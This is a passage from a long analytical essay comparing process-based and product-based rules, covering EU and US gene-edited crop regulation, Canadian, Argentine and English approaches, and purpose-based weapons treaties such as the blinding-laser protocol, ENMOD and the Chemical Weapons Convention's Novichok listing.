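The process rule lasted a quarter of a century partly through inertia, but it also had a rationale. In 1990 there were hardly any modified crops, so regulators could not list the ways in which one might go wrong. They did know which plants came from a method that nobody had much experience with. The method was therefore a reasonable proxy for the lack of knowledge that worried them. Consumer groups accepted the rule as a temporary arrangement. In 1992, according to Verfassungsblog, the European consumer organisation BEUC told the Commission that a quicker procedure might follow for some products once authorities had gathered experience.

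Much of that experience now exists. According to Verfassungsblog, which strongly favours the reform, decades of risk assessments of conventional genetic modification have identified no new hazards. The argument about speed remains more convincing. Even if each edited plant is as safe as an irradiated one, breeders can make many more of them, with several changes at once, so a small risk per plant adds up. That would support monitoring how many edited varieties farmers grow more than it would support a full assessment of a single deletion that already exists in nature.

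Consumer choice does not depend on risk. People pay more for eggs from hens that live outdoors because they care about the hens, even if no laboratory could tell the eggs apart. Someone may object to gene editing in the same way, perhaps because of who owns the patents, and a rule based on the finished plant does not tell that person which products to avoid. In 2024 researchers at the University of Bayreuth convened a citizens' jury on the new techniques. Labelling divided the jurors more than any other issue, but they agreed to recommend listing edited ingredients separately from GMOs. Verfassungsblog, by contrast, cites Commission polling that found few Europeans are afraid of GMOs, and economists who suggest that shoppers often will not pay the true cost of such preferences.

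Organic farming has the most at stake. Its standards govern how farmers produce food, and EU organic rules forbid GMOs, so an organic farmer needs to know how the breeder made the seed. But the same rules allow seed from plants that breeders mutated with radiation or chemicals, which is hard to justify in principle. Confédération paysanne was more consistent, since it wanted controls on at least some of those plants too.

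### What the 2026 Regulation changes

On 17 June 2026, eight years after the Court's ruling, the European Parliament and the Council adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1388. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and edited plants stay under the old rules until then. The Regulation divides "NGT plants", named after the EU's term "new genomic techniques", into two categories.

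An NGT plant is a genetically modified plant produced by targeted mutagenesis, cisgenesis or both. Targeted mutagenesis changes DNA at chosen locations. Cisgenesis inserts genetic material already available to conventional breeders, from the same species or from one that can cross with it, even if the cross needs laboratory help. The finished plant must not contain DNA from outside this "gene pool". So a potato with a blight-resistance gene from a wild potato can be an NGT plant, but maize with a bacterial gene can't.

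To reach category 1, the plant must meet numerical limits:

- For targeted mutagenesis, each substitution or insertion may involve at most 20 nucleotides (DNA letters), while a deletion may be of any size. There may be at most three such changes in each stretch of DNA that codes for a protein, not counting introns (the parts that the cell cuts out before making the protein) or the sequences that regulate the gene.
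- For cisgenesis, the breeder may insert or swap in an unbroken sequence of any length from the gene pool, or invert or move a stretch of the plant's own DNA. The change must not interrupt one of the plant's genes, unless the resulting combination already occurs in the gene pool.
- All the changes together may not exceed 20 per monoploid genome, meaning per single set of chromosomes. That makes 40 for barley, which has two sets, 80 for an ordinary potato with four and 120 for bread wheat with six.

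Herbicide tolerance and production of a known insecticidal substance exclude a plant from category 1, however small the genetic change. Any NGT plant that doesn't meet all the conditions for category 1 goes into category 2.

The GMO rules do not apply to category 1 plants once the breeder has obtained a decision confirming that status. Before a field trial, a national authority has 30 working days to check the request, other governments and the Commission have 20 days to object, and the authority then has 10 working days to decide. The process takes about eleven weeks if nobody objects. The authority checks only whether the plant fits the definition and does not assess its risks.

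Category 2 plants remain GMOs and need an authorisation and a risk assessment, which regulators can tailor to the plant. The European Food Safety Authority normally has six months to give its opinion on a food or feed application. A developer who can show that no method could identify the plant may use adapted testing requirements, so the lack of a method should no longer stall applications. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) confirms that governments may still ban cultivation of category 2 plants on their territory.

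Food from category 2 plants carries a GMO label. Sellers may also list the traits the breeder changed, but they must list all of them. Food from category 1 plants needs no label, but the seed must be labelled "NGT-1" with an identification number, and a public database will describe the techniques used to make each plant. The information is easier to collect from the company selling the seed, because it knows how it made the plant and the baker may not.

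### The barley under both laws

If a breeder uses CRISPR to delete eight DNA letters from both copies of barley's *Mlo* gene, then breeds out the gene for the cutting enzyme, the barley is still a GMO under the 2018 ruling. The breeder needs consent even for a field trial, and cannot supply a test that distinguishes the plant from barley in which X-rays produced the same deletion.

Under the new law, the breeder sends the authority the DNA sequence, a description of the method and evidence that no foreign DNA remains. A deletion of eight letters is within the limits, which allow deletions of any length. It counts as one of the three changes permitted in that coding sequence and at most two of the 40 permitted in the plant. Mildew resistance is not an excluded trait, so the plant is category 1.

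If the breeder instead changes one letter of a different gene so that the barley survives a herbicide, the plant goes into category 2, even though the edit is smaller. Breeders have long used chemicals to produce herbicide-tolerant crops, and a plant with the identical change made that way stays exempt. The table also includes a barley with an insertion of 30 invented letters.

| Barley plant | Now | From 17 July 2028 | Label from 2028 | On organic farms |
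|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray deletion in *Mlo* | exempt | exempt | none | allowed |
| The same deletion by CRISPR | GMO | category 1 | seed only | banned |
| Herbicide tolerance from one letter, by chemical mutagenesis | exempt | exempt | none | allowed |
| The same letter changed by CRISPR | GMO | category 2 | GMO label | banned |
| CRISPR insertion of 30 invented letters | GMO | category 2 | GMO label | banned |

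### Is the new law product-based?

Many accounts of the EU reform describe a move to regulating edited plants based on their final genetic make-up "rather than on how they were ...", as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU approves lighter-touch regulation of gene editing in plants* (2026) puts it. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*, which draws on Parliament's press service, gives much the same account.

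Officials count the changes in the finished plant, so a gene that the breeder inserted and then removed does not affect the result. The definitions do not name CRISPR. Any future tool that changes DNA at chosen locations would count as targeted mutagenesis, so the law should still work if new tools replace today's enzymes.

But the table has two pairs of plants with the same DNA change and different legal status, which could not happen under a purely product-based law. Only plants made by targeted mutagenesis or cisgenesis can enter either category. According to the preamble, herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds or heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique", yet the Regulation addresses that concern only for plants bred with one of the new techniques.

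The excluded traits also depend on the breeder's intention, which makes this part of the law a purpose definition. The test is whether herbicide tolerance is among the traits "intended to be conveyed", so a plant edited for drought resistance that unexpectedly survives a weedkiller would pass. The check starts with the breeder's declaration and scientific evidence linking each change to its intended effect.

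Crossing shows the role of process most clearly. The offspring of category 1 plants stay in category 1 if nobody edits them further, and they need no new check. Take two barley lines, each with the full 40 changes but in different places. A breeder can cross them and, over a few generations, select a plant with all 80. That plant is category 1. A laboratory that made the same 80 changes directly would have a category 2 plant, with a risk assessment to pay for. (If a breeder edits a category 1 plant a second time, the authority must check it again. Verfassungsblog finds it unclear whether the result could qualify, although the limits seem to count every change that the new techniques have introduced.)

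Organic farming rules depend almost entirely on process. The Regulation treats Category 1 plants as equivalent to conventional ones but bars organic farmers from using them. It describes this ban as provisional, pending further study of whether gene editing fits organic principles. Accidental or technically unavoidable traces do not break the organic rules. This exception was probably necessary, since an inspector could not prove where an eight-letter deletion came from and, according to Verfassungsblog, such distinctions are probably unenforceable along global supply chains. Organic producers will depend on seed labels to avoid these plants.

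The Regulation therefore tests the product, but only for plants made by certain processes. Arkansas's cloning ban also requires both a technique and an outcome, but the combination narrows a prohibition rather than relief from regulation. Keeping the process condition has a practical advantage, because if the numerical limits applied to every new variety, officials would have to examine thousands of conventionally bred plants each year, and many irradiated ones would probably fail.

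An invented DNA sequence of 20 letters can be inserted without a risk assessment, while one of 21 letters needs an assessment, though no one thinks the danger jumps between the two. According to Verfassungsblog, such distinctions have a thin scientific basis, and some people find the exemption too generous while others find it too narrow to attract investment.

Unlike the 2001 Directive, the Regulation lets the Commission revise the numbers, but only after publishing a report showing that they no longer match what occurs in nature or conventional breeding. Parliament or the Council can block the change within two months. Verfassungsblog says the Commission can also add or remove excluded traits, but the adopted text gives it no such power over herbicide tolerance and insecticides. The Commission cannot extend the law to other techniques, or to animals and microorganisms, which stay under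 the old GMO rules, as the European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* notes. If breeders adopt a method that is neither targeted mutagenesis nor cisgenesis, their plants will fall under the 2001 Directive until legislators act again.

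## Have rules keyed to the finished plant aged better?

In 1986, fifteen years before the EU passed its process-based Directive, the US government promised to regulate the products of genetic engineering and not the method. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy set out this policy in the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology. It needed no new statute, because the Department of Agriculture (USDA), the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration would apply their existing laws on crops, pesticides and food.

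USDA had no law about modified crops, but it had a 1957 law against plant pests, meaning bacteria, viruses, insects and other organisms that injure plants. Maize is not a plant pest, so the department needed some link between the law and the crop. In 1987 its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) issued a rule known as part 340, which required permission for an engineered plant if a plant pest had supplied some of its DNA or carried the DNA into it. A policy about products therefore came to depend on how the plant was made.

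### Regulating a crop because of a bacterium

The link worked because most developers used the same tool, *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants by inserting some of its own DNA into their cells. Engineers replace the tumour genes with the gene they want to transfer, and the bacterium delivers it. *Milk-Protein Soybeans And Fern-Derived Insect Resistance* (2026), an article by the law firm Duane Morris, gives insect-resistant maize as an example. Neither the maize nor the bacterium that supplies the insecticide gene is a plant pest, but *Agrobacterium* is, so APHIS regulates the maize.

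The developer must then get a permit for field trials or, for some lower-risk plants, notify APHIS. To sell the crop without these controls, the developer petitions APHIS with data showing that the plant is unlikely to pose a greater pest risk than its unmodified parent.

Plants often fall under part 340 for reasons that have little to do with their new traits. In November 2026 APHIS invited comments on a soybean that Mozza Foods had engineered to make three cow's milk proteins. According to Duane Morris, Mozza's petition explains that the soybean falls under part 340 because *Agrobacterium* delivered the genes and because the plant contains some short sequences from that bacterium and a cauliflower virus, which only control how active the genes are. APHIS has already concluded in a draft assessment that the soybean is unlikely to pose a greater pest risk than an ordinary one.

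### The bluegrass that fell outside the rule

Scotts Miracle-Gro, an Ohio lawn-care company, wanted to sell Kentucky bluegrass that survives the weedkiller glyphosate. It took the tolerance gene from thale cress, a small weed used in genetics research, and other DNA from rice and maize. It delivered the DNA with a gene gun, which shoots coated metal particles into plant cells, so it did not need *Agrobacterium*. In September 2010 Scotts asked APHIS to confirm that part 340 did not apply.

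APHIS agreed in July 2011. In its notice, *Regulatory Status of Kentucky Bluegrass Genetically Engineered for Herbicide Tolerance* (2011), it reasoned that bluegrass is not a plant pest, that none of the added DNA came from one, and that the method did not involve one. Scotts could therefore run field trials without permits and sell the grass without federal approval, as Pollack (2011) reported in the New York Times article *U.S.D.A. Ruling on Bluegrass Stirs Cries of Lax Regulation*.

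Critics were alarmed partly because another engineered grass, a creeping bentgrass that Scotts and Monsanto had designed to survive glyphosate, had already escaped from company test plots and established itself in the wild. That grass did fall under part 340, and in 2015 the companies were still petitioning APHIS to release it. Anyone worried about herbicide-resistant grass spreading would have the same questions about both plants. An official can learn almost nothing about whether a lawn grass will spread from where its DNA came from or how that DNA got into the cell.

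APHIS also decided, based on a weed risk assessment, not to list the bluegrass as a noxious weed, according to its *Proposed Rules and Other Federal Register Notices*. But part 340 did not require anyone to supply field data first.

Scotts used the same route for two more grasses. In the letter *Enhanced Turfgrass Quality St. Augustinegrass*, Shank (2012), a Scotts vice-president, cited the bluegrass decision and told APHIS that the company planned trials of that grass. Scotts Miracle-Gro's *Enhanced Turfgrass Quality Tall Fescue* (2013) did the same for a third species, modified with "the same transformation methods". Scotts was open about this and broke no rule. Once a developer knew which ingredients to avoid, it could choose whether to be regulated.

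Gene editing widened the gap, since an edited plant may contain no DNA from a pest or any other species. In 2016 APHIS told a Pennsylvania State University scientist that part 340 did not cover the mushroom he had edited with CRISPR to brown more slowly. The Genetic Literacy Project's *European Union*, a page on a website that tracks gene-editing rules, lists the mushroom as "approved" in the United States, but APHIS had only confirmed that it needed no approval.

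### Fifteen years of rewriting

APHIS knew that the trigger was a poor fit. The Plant Protection Act of 2000 let the agency regulate as a noxious weed any plant that could injure crops, livestock, public health or the environment. APHIS uses this power through a separate rule, part 360, which lists weeds by species or other botanical group. Part 360 takes no account of method, so if engineering made a harmless species weedy, the rule would cover the new plant only if APHIS listed the ordinary version too.

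The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) recounts the attempts to fix this. In 2008 APHIS proposed adding weed risk to part 340. It received more than 88,000 comments and withdrew the proposal in 2015. In January 2017 it tried again, describing its existing definition as both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. It proposed to assess engineered plants for weediness but exempt those that breeders could have produced by traditional methods or by mutation with chemicals or radiation. It received 203 comments and withdrew the proposal that November.

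APHIS finished a third version, the SECURE rule, in May 2020. Officials would judge the combination of plant, trait and "mechanism of action", meaning the biochemical process by which the DNA produces the trait. Once they found that a combination posed no plant-pest risk, later plants with the same combination were exempt, regardless of delivery method. The rule also exempted plants with certain single changes that conventional breeding could achieve, such as one deletion or the swap of one DNA letter. APHIS left out the weed trigger it had proposed twice.

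Farming, food-safety and environmental groups sued. Hogan Lovells' *Federal district judge vacates key provisions of US Department of Agriculture* lists among their complaints that the exemptions handed the government's authority to private parties. On 2 December 2024 the court cancelled the rule. The judge rejected the argument that the Plant Protection Act required APHIS to add a weed trigger, but found that the agency had not explained why it left one out. In 2017 APHIS had written that harmful plants "may entirely escape regulation" under part 340. In 2020 it said that its weed rules had "functioned well over the years", without addressing its earlier criticisms.

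In this part of the judgment, the judge faulted APHIS's reasoning, but that does not show that officials could not regulate by trait. Cancelling the 2020 rule also did little to fix the problem that troubled the judge, because it revived the previous rule, under which the bluegrass had escaped review.

### What USDA has done since

APHIS restored the old text of the federal regulations in June 2025, so in 2026 developers are again filing petitions under a 1987 trigger. One petition was for an American chestnut that the State University of New York had engineered to tolerate the fungus that nearly wiped out the species. The university needed permission because it had used a different plant pest to engineer the tree. APHIS released the tree from part 340 on 28 August 2026, according to National Law Review's *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*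 (2026).

USDA is considering a much larger change. Its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), published on 15 May, states that decades of reviews have not revealed materially different risks in engineered plants and microorganisms. It asks whether APHIS should stop distinguishing engineered organisms from conventional ones, and whether part 330, the general rule on moving plant pests, could replace part 340.

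The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that campaigns for agricultural biotechnology, supports the move. Its *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations* (2026) proposes "red flag" criteria that would trigger review of any new plant, however the breeder made it. The Weed Science Society of America's *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), a comment on the society's website, urges APHIS to keep part 340 at least until the staff who run part 330 have a comparable scientific framework.

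A smaller reform has been delayed. USDA planned to exempt products it had already reviewed, as well as plants and microbes that the Environmental Protection Agency regulates. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reported a target of March 2026. The next official agenda moved the target to July, and National Law Review's *USDA's 2026 Unified Agenda Includes Biobased Product and Biotechnology Rulemakings* (2026) found nothing published by 3 August.

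### Canada regulates the trait

Canada comes closest to a rule based only on the finished plant. Its seed regulations require an environmental assessment before anyone releases a "plant with novel traits". Whatever the breeding method, a trait is novel if a breeder introduced it deliberately through a specific genetic change and it is not substantially equivalent, in use and safety, to a trait of the same species already grown in Canada. Assessors consider whether the plant could become a weed, pass its genes to wild relatives, act as a pest or harm other species.

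In 1995 Canadian regulators assessed three kinds of herbicide-tolerant canola. Monsanto and AgrEvo had inserted bacterial genes into theirs. Pioneer Hi-Bred had used chemical mutagenesis, so part 340 would not have applied to its canola. Canada assessed all three because herbicide-tolerant canola raises the same questions in the field however it was made.

The definition also needed no amendment to cover CRISPR. The main complaint about it is that "novel" is vague. Suppose a breeder crosses two peas and gets one with 27 per cent protein, where Canadian varieties have 23 per cent. The regulations set no threshold for deciding whether this is a new trait or more of an old one. She has to judge that herself, and if she wrongly decides not to notify the government, she could make an unauthorised release. Novelty is also an odd proxy for risk. A trait that farmers elsewhere have grown safely for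 decades can be novel in Canada, and a trait can stop being novel without becoming safer.

The other complaint is about cost. A breeder who uses only crossing or chemical mutation would face no GMO paperwork in the EU or the United States, but may have to pay for an assessment in Canada. Breeders argue that this encourages them to drop unusual plants and make small improvements to familiar ones. That is a drawback of treating methods equally, though a defender could reply that unusual plants most need checking.

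Even Canada has in part moved back towards regulating by method. In 2022 Health Canada, which assesses the safety of novel foods, published guidance on when a food from a new plant variety counts as novel. Under one criterion, the food is novel if the plant contains inserted foreign DNA. This is formally a test of the product, because an inspector can find foreign DNA in the finished plant, but hardly any breeder could produce a plant that meets the criterion without genetic engineering.

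### Argentina and England compare the plant with older ones

Argentina's Resolution 173 of 2015 lets developers using new breeding techniques ask officials whether a plant is a GMO. The country's biosafety commission checks each case for a "new combination of genetic material", which in practice means DNA that the developer assembled and that remains permanently in the genome. A developer who inserted a gene temporarily, for example to make the CRISPR enzyme, must show that the final plant no longer carries it. If the commission finds no new combination, the plant falls outside the GMO rules. Developers can ask while the plant is still a design, which gives investors an early answer.

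Under England's Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023, a plant is "precision bred" if modern biotechnology changed its genome and every resulting feature is stable and could have come from traditional processes. The Act's list of these processes includes mutation with chemicals or radiation. To market such a plant, the developer notifies the government, and an expert committee reports on whether the plant fits the definition. The scheme opened for plants in November 2025. The Act has no numerical limit on genetic changes and no excluded traits, so an edited herbicide-tolerant crop can qualify in England, while the EU's 2026 regulation will keep it under GMO law.

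American food labelling depends on a similar comparison. The statute at issue in *Natural Grocers v Vilsack* (2022), a lawsuit over the labels, counts food as bioengineered only if it contains DNA modified by laboratory recombination and the change "could not otherwise be obtained through conventional breeding or found in nature".

The table applies these rules to herbicide-tolerant canola, assuming the trait is new to Canadian canola. It leaves out the other American agencies, which may have their own requirements.

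| How the breeder made the canola | US, part 340 | Canada | Argentina | England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical mutation of one DNA letter | no review | assessment | no review | no review |
| The same letter changed by CRISPR, with no plant pest used | no review | assessment | not a GMO, after the commission checks | precision bred, after notification |
| Gene from an unrelated plant, delivered by *Agrobacterium* | permit or notification | assessment | GMO | GMO |
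| The same gene, delivered by gene gun with no pest DNA | no review | assessment | GMO | GMO |

Part 340 treats the plants in the last two rows differently, although they have the same gene and trait. Argentina and England treat those plants alike but separate the first two rows. A breeder who used CRISPR has to submit evidence to an official, while a breeder who used a chemical to make what may be an identical plant does not.

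The test of whether a plant "could have resulted from traditional processes" also depends on technique, because officials must decide what older techniques can do. If barley mutates at the rate geneticists have measured in thale cress, about seven changes per billion DNA letters in each generation, a given letter would change in roughly one plant in 70 million. A breeder could expect to find one such plant in about 24 hectares. Two given letters would change together in about one plant in five thousand trillion, and finding that plant would take more than a billion hectares, roughly all the world's cropland.

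Yet a breeder who found the two changes separately could cross the plants and have both within a few years. The English Act allows for selection alongside traditional processes, so two changes could qualify, and by the same reasoning so could twenty or two hundred. Someone has to decide how long to assume a breeder would keep crossing and selecting. EU legislators set a number, while England leaves the judgement to its committee.

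### How the rules do on the three tests

Canada's rule covers new methods best. Argentina and England also handle them well, because they judge a new editing tool by what it leaves in the plant. Part 340 does worst, because its coverage depended on a tool that developers could replace.

None of the four rules is good at exempting harmless plants. Part 340 regulates plants because a disarmed bacterium was used to make them, and Canada's rule can cover a plant bred by ordinary crossing. Argentina and England exempt most plants with small edits from GMO rules, but they apply those rules to every plant with a gene from an unrelated species, including plants whose risks officials have assessed many times. The 2020 American rule handled these repeatedly assessed plants better than any of the four, through its list of cleared combinations.

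Part 340 is the easiest rule to check in advance, since a developer's records show where the DNA came from, but outsiders may not be able to find this out. Duane Morris notes that a 2026 petition from Pioneer for insect-resistant maize does not state why the plant falls under part 340, and that the company redacted the gene names and the delivery method as confidential. In Argentina and England, a laboratory can sequence the plant to look for foreign DNA, but cannot tell an edited DNA base from a mutated one. Canadian officials need evidence about how the trait behaves, which takes longer to collect, and they rely on breeders to recognise a novel trait and report it.

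### Costs, approvals and everything else

There is little published evidence on costs. The Breakthrough Institute puts the average cost of developing and authorising a new engineered trait at $115 million, of which about $44 million (38 per cent) goes on regulatory science and registration. These figures come from the four largest biotechnology companies for 2017 to 2022. Such companies seek approval in several countries, so the figures do not isolate the cost of part 340, and they include no comparison with a product-based rule. The institute also calculates that large companies filed about 77 per cent of petitions in 2015 to 2020 and 2025. This fits its argument that the process shuts out small developers, but they might file few petitions under any rule because they lack the money to develop engineered crops.

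The institute reports that over a third of companies working on new genomic techniques cut back or stopped after the EU Court's 2018 ruling, which changed the legal status of edited plants while the science stayed the same. This is a stronger sign that definitions matter, but the companies have an interest in lighter rules, which the institute also supports.

Comparisons between countries are weaker evidence still. The Genetic Literacy Project sorted 34 countries at the end of 2019 and found about as many product-based systems as process-based ones. It thought product-based countries tended to approve more crops, with plenty of exceptions. Brazil and Argentina became major growers under different approaches, while Japan grew no modified crops commercially despite a product-based system. The project classed the United States as product-based, which is true of the 1986 policy but not of the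 trigger in part 340. That error in the best-known case makes the overall pattern hard to trust.

Many of developers' complaints have little to do with the definition. In 2012 APHIS began holding two rounds of public comment on some petitions. It went back to one in March 2025, after finding that the first round had not significantly affected its work on 34 petitions, according to Mondaq's *APHIS Evaluates Petitions Reviewed Under 2012 Process*. In July 2025 it stopped preparing a separate environmental analysis for each petition. Neither change altered which plants it regulates. The regulations give it 180 days to answer a petition, but Duane Morris reports that reviews often take longer.

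The chestnut's delay had several causes. The university first petitioned in 2020, so the process took more than six years. It had to petition because of the regulatory trigger, but part of the delay came from its own mistake. In 2023 it emerged that researchers had been testing a different engineered line from the one named in the petition.

Politics and markets matter as well. The court cancelled the SECURE rule after it had been fully in force for little more than three years, which was too short to see whether regulating by trait would have brought more crops to market. In Canada, Monsanto gave up its herbicide-tolerant wheat in 2004 when foreign buyers threatened to stop buying Canadian wheat. Meeting every condition in the seed regulations would not have guaranteed customers.

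## Can a ban on a purpose or effect do without a list of techniques?

Crop regulators can test a finished plant for foreign DNA. Weapons are often harder to recognise, because the same laser or chemical also has ordinary uses. Treaty drafters have therefore banned some weapons by purpose or effect and left the technique open. Cloning bans that depend on an intent to start a pregnancy work similarly, but the weapons treaties provide more evidence because governments have argued over them for decades.

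### Lasers designed to blind

In October 1995 governments meeting in Vienna added a protocol on blinding lasers to a 1980 convention on conventional weapons. It forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", meaning vision with the naked eye or ordinary glasses. The ban applies even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. The protocol doesn't specify a wavelength, power or type of laser, but it still names one broad technique, the laser, so a weapon that blinded people by other means would fall outside it.

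No army had openly adopted such a weapon by then, though a Chinese manufacturer was already marketing one. The CIA has said that Iraqi lasers caused more than 4,000 documented eye casualties among Iranian soldiers in the war of 1980 to 1988, enough to suggest that Iraq used some of the lasers to injure eyes deliberately.

The United States at first opposed a ban. In January 1995 its delegate, Michael Matheson, argued that the difficulties a ban would cause for legitimate military lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Armies use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable the enemy's optical equipment. The word "designed" keeps all of these uses lawful. A rangefinder that blinds a soldier by accident is lawful, and so is a laser aimed at a tank's sight, even if it injures the gunner looking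 through it. A dazzler, meant to blind people for a few seconds, is lawful because the effect is not permanent. A summary by the Federation of American Scientists notes that states must take all feasible precautions against accidental blinding, but that the protocol does not restrict laser systems in combat.

An inspector could not reliably tell a dazzler from a blinding weapon by testing it. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so it can be roughly a hundred times as intense at 100 metres as at a kilometre. The same device might dazzle at a kilometre and destroy a retina at 100 metres. An accuser would need specifications, training manuals or test reports to show what the designers intended, and armies seldom hand these over.

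Nobody has publicly confirmed that a member state has used a banned laser since 1995, but this is weak evidence that the ban works. The protocol has no inspectors, and it does not forbid states to make or keep blinding weapons, so there is little to inspect. A soldier's eye injury doesn't show what the laser was for. Armies may also have lost interest in blinding lasers, since a laser that knocks out a tank's sights is probably more useful than one that blinds a single soldier.

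### Storms and earthquakes as weapons

A convention that states began signing in 1977 forbids the hostile use of "environmental modification techniques". The ban was partly aimed at techniques that did not yet exist. American aircraft had seeded clouds over supply routes in Southeast Asia to prolong the rains, but nobody could set off an earthquake or steer a hurricane. In July 1972 the US government renounced hostile climate modification even if it later proved feasible, according to FAS's *Environmental Modification Convention*.

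The definition covers any technique for changing the earth or outer space through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes, so it doesn't matter which technique a state finds. The limits come from three conditions, which ICRC's *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026), a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, sets out. The use must be hostile, it must cause destruction, damage or injury to another member state, and its effects must be widespread, long-lasting or severe. The negotiators recorded what they meant by these words:

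- Widespread effects cover several hundred square kilometres.
- Long-lasting effects continue for months, or about a season.
- Severe effects cause significant harm or disruption to people's lives, the economy, natural resources or other things of value.

Any one of these is enough. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions limits environmental damage in war, whatever the means used. It requires the damage to be all three of widespread, long-term and severe, a threshold that far fewer attacks reach.

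Suppose an army seeds clouds to turn a supply road to mud, and rain falls on 60 square kilometres for four days. The effects are neither widespread nor long-lasting, and they may not be severe. If the wind shifts and the same flight soaks 400 square kilometres, the army has broken the treaty. Neither the pilot nor an inspector who examined the aircraft the day before could have known which would happen. A test based on effects can be applied only after the event, so it can help assign blame but cannot prevent the harm.

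The negotiators partly dealt with this problem by adding a list. It includes earthquakes, tsunamis, upsets in a region's ecological balance and changes in weather patterns, ocean currents and the ozone layer, among others. They recorded that these would or could reasonably be expected to reach the threshold, so a government planning to cause a tsunami knows in advance that the treaty forbids it. Whether the treaty covers the rain-making army depends on whether four days of rain is a change in "weather patterns". The Geneva protocol addresses timing more directly by forbidding methods that "may be expected" to cause the damage.

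Even afterwards, a victim state would have to show that a storm was not natural. The state can complain to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto, or ask for a committee of experts to establish the facts.

Governments have hardly updated the convention. Some tried to clarify or remove the threshold during the negotiations and again at the review conferences, but they never reached consensus, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*. The 1992 review conference did agree that the ban covers hostile use of herbicides if it meets the conditions. No review conference has met since. When the UN asked members in 2013 whether they wanted one, fewer than the required ten said yes.

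### A ban on poisons, with a list for inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, combines a purpose definition with lists of chemicals. The definition, called the general purpose criterion, exempts toxic chemicals only when their type and quantity fit a permitted purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement such as riot control.

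The condition about types and quantities lets an accuser infer purpose without a confession. A laboratory that tests gas masks can justify keeping a few grams of nerve agent, but not several tonnes. The condition works well against an army's stockpile but is much less useful against an assassin, who needs only a tiny amount.

An annex to the treaty lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 has the strictest controls and covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with substantial peaceful uses, and Schedule 3 includes some that industry makes in large quantities. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Chlorine is on none of them, but a chlorine bomb is still a chemical weapon. OPCW investigators have found reasonable grounds to blame the Syrian air force for several chlorine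 attacks.

The schedules change what an inspector has to prove. States must declare facilities that work with Schedule 1 chemicals above small amounts. If inspectors find an undeclared facility, the state has broken the rules whatever it meant to do with the chemical. With an unlisted chemical, inspectors would have to show what it was for. The general purpose criterion extends the ban to newly invented poisons, while the schedules list specific chemicals that inspectors can test for by taking a sample.

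### Novichoks, banned but not listed

Soviet chemists began developing the nerve agents known as Novichoks in the 1970s. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not try to include them in the treaty's schedules of chemicals, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new class of poison. The 1993 schedules therefore left Novichoks out, although the general purpose criterion covered any that a state held as weapons.

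In March 2018 somebody used a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent. That summer Dawn Sturgess, a woman in a nearby town, died after spraying herself with the same poison from a discarded perfume bottle. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The poisonings counted as uses of a chemical weapon without any amendment to the treaty.

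The omission mattered for declarations and inspections. Before the amendment, a state could make a little Novichok and call it research into protective equipment. The schedules gave it no duty to report the laboratory, and inspectors had no routine reason to visit. States still had to declare all their chemical weapons, listed or not, and Britain accused Russia of having failed for years to declare its programmes. States must also declare former weapons plants, which in OPCW's text of the treaty include some that made unlisted chemicals. But the text exempts those with a capacity below one tonne a year, and an assassination requires far less than that.

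In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1, and Russia made a rival proposal the next month. The joint proposal left four positions on the molecule open, and each could hold a chain of up to ten carbon atoms. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, calculated how many molecules this allows. There are 879 such chains. Two of the positions can also hold a hydrogen atom, so each has 880 options. The other two are on the same nitrogen atom, so their order doesn't matter and they allow 386,760 combinations. Multiplying 880 by 880 by 386,760 gives about 300 billion molecules, before counting chains that form rings. Russia's proposal allowed only one or two carbon atoms at each position and covered seven molecules.

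Critics of the joint text, including Russia, pointed out that some of the 300 billion chemicals might not be very toxic. Such breadth would be worrying in a criminal ban, but it is much less of a problem in a schedule, because the OPCW's scientific advisers could find no commercial use for any of these families. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine also don't have to declare the work.

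The member states adopted both proposals in November 2019, after Russia dropped a disputed group of chemicals from its proposal. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack. From then on, according to OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a state working with the newly listed chemicals had to give the location and a technical description of the facility, report past and planned work every year, and accept inspections.

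These duties did not cover work done before June 2020 or facilities that states had already dismantled by then. A month after the attack on Skripal, Russia announced that it would demolish a research centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, chemists had first developed Novichoks. Costanzi and Koblentz noted that Russia would never have to declare the centre if it was demolished before the new rules took effect.

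The listing did lead states to provide information about other work. By the end of 2023, they had declared 84 of the newly added chemicals, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* page of NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty.

### Proving what a poison was for

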